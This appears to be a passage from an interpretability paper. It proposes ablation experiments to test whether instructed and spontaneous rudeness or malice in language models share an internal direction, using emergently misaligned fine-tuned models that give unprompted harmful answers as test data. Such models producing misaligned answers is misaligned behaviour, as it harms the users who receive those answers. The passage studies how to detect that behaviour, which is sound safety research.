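A high cosine between an instructed and a spontaneous vector would be consistent with both views, since under either one the model may use one concept of rudeness in two ways. Removing the instructed direction from the activations would be a better test. If instructed and spontaneous rudeness share a mechanism, this should reduce both by similar amounts. If the direction mainly represents carrying out an instruction, removing it should reduce instructed rudeness and leave spontaneous rudeness mostly unchanged. Removing random directions of similar influence would show how much of either reduction comes from general disruption.

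Playing a role might also have its own direction. To find it, researchers could instruct a model to play many characters, some rude and some polite, and compare these responses with equally rude or polite ones it gave without a role. Any difference that held across all the characters would be a candidate for the acting direction. Researchers could then remove this component from a rudeness vector. The objection that the vector captures acting would be much weaker if the vector still steered the model and identified uninstructed rudeness, and stronger if it stopped working.

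Emergently misaligned models are a convenient source of bad behavior that no instruction asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 24 questions, or 1,200 per model. At the rates they report, about 72 of Llama's answers were misaligned, as were about 151 from a publicly available Qwen 2.5 14B model. Some questions probably produced both misaligned and aligned answers, which would allow a difference of means to be computed within each of those questions.

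Researchers could then run both tests on these answers, using an instructed vector for malice made from the original model. If instructed and spontaneous malice share machinery, the misaligned answers should score higher on this vector than the others, and removing it should make them rarer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have rotated the relevant direction, as it rotated the one for truth. Recomputing the vector in the fine-tuned model would show whether that was the reason.
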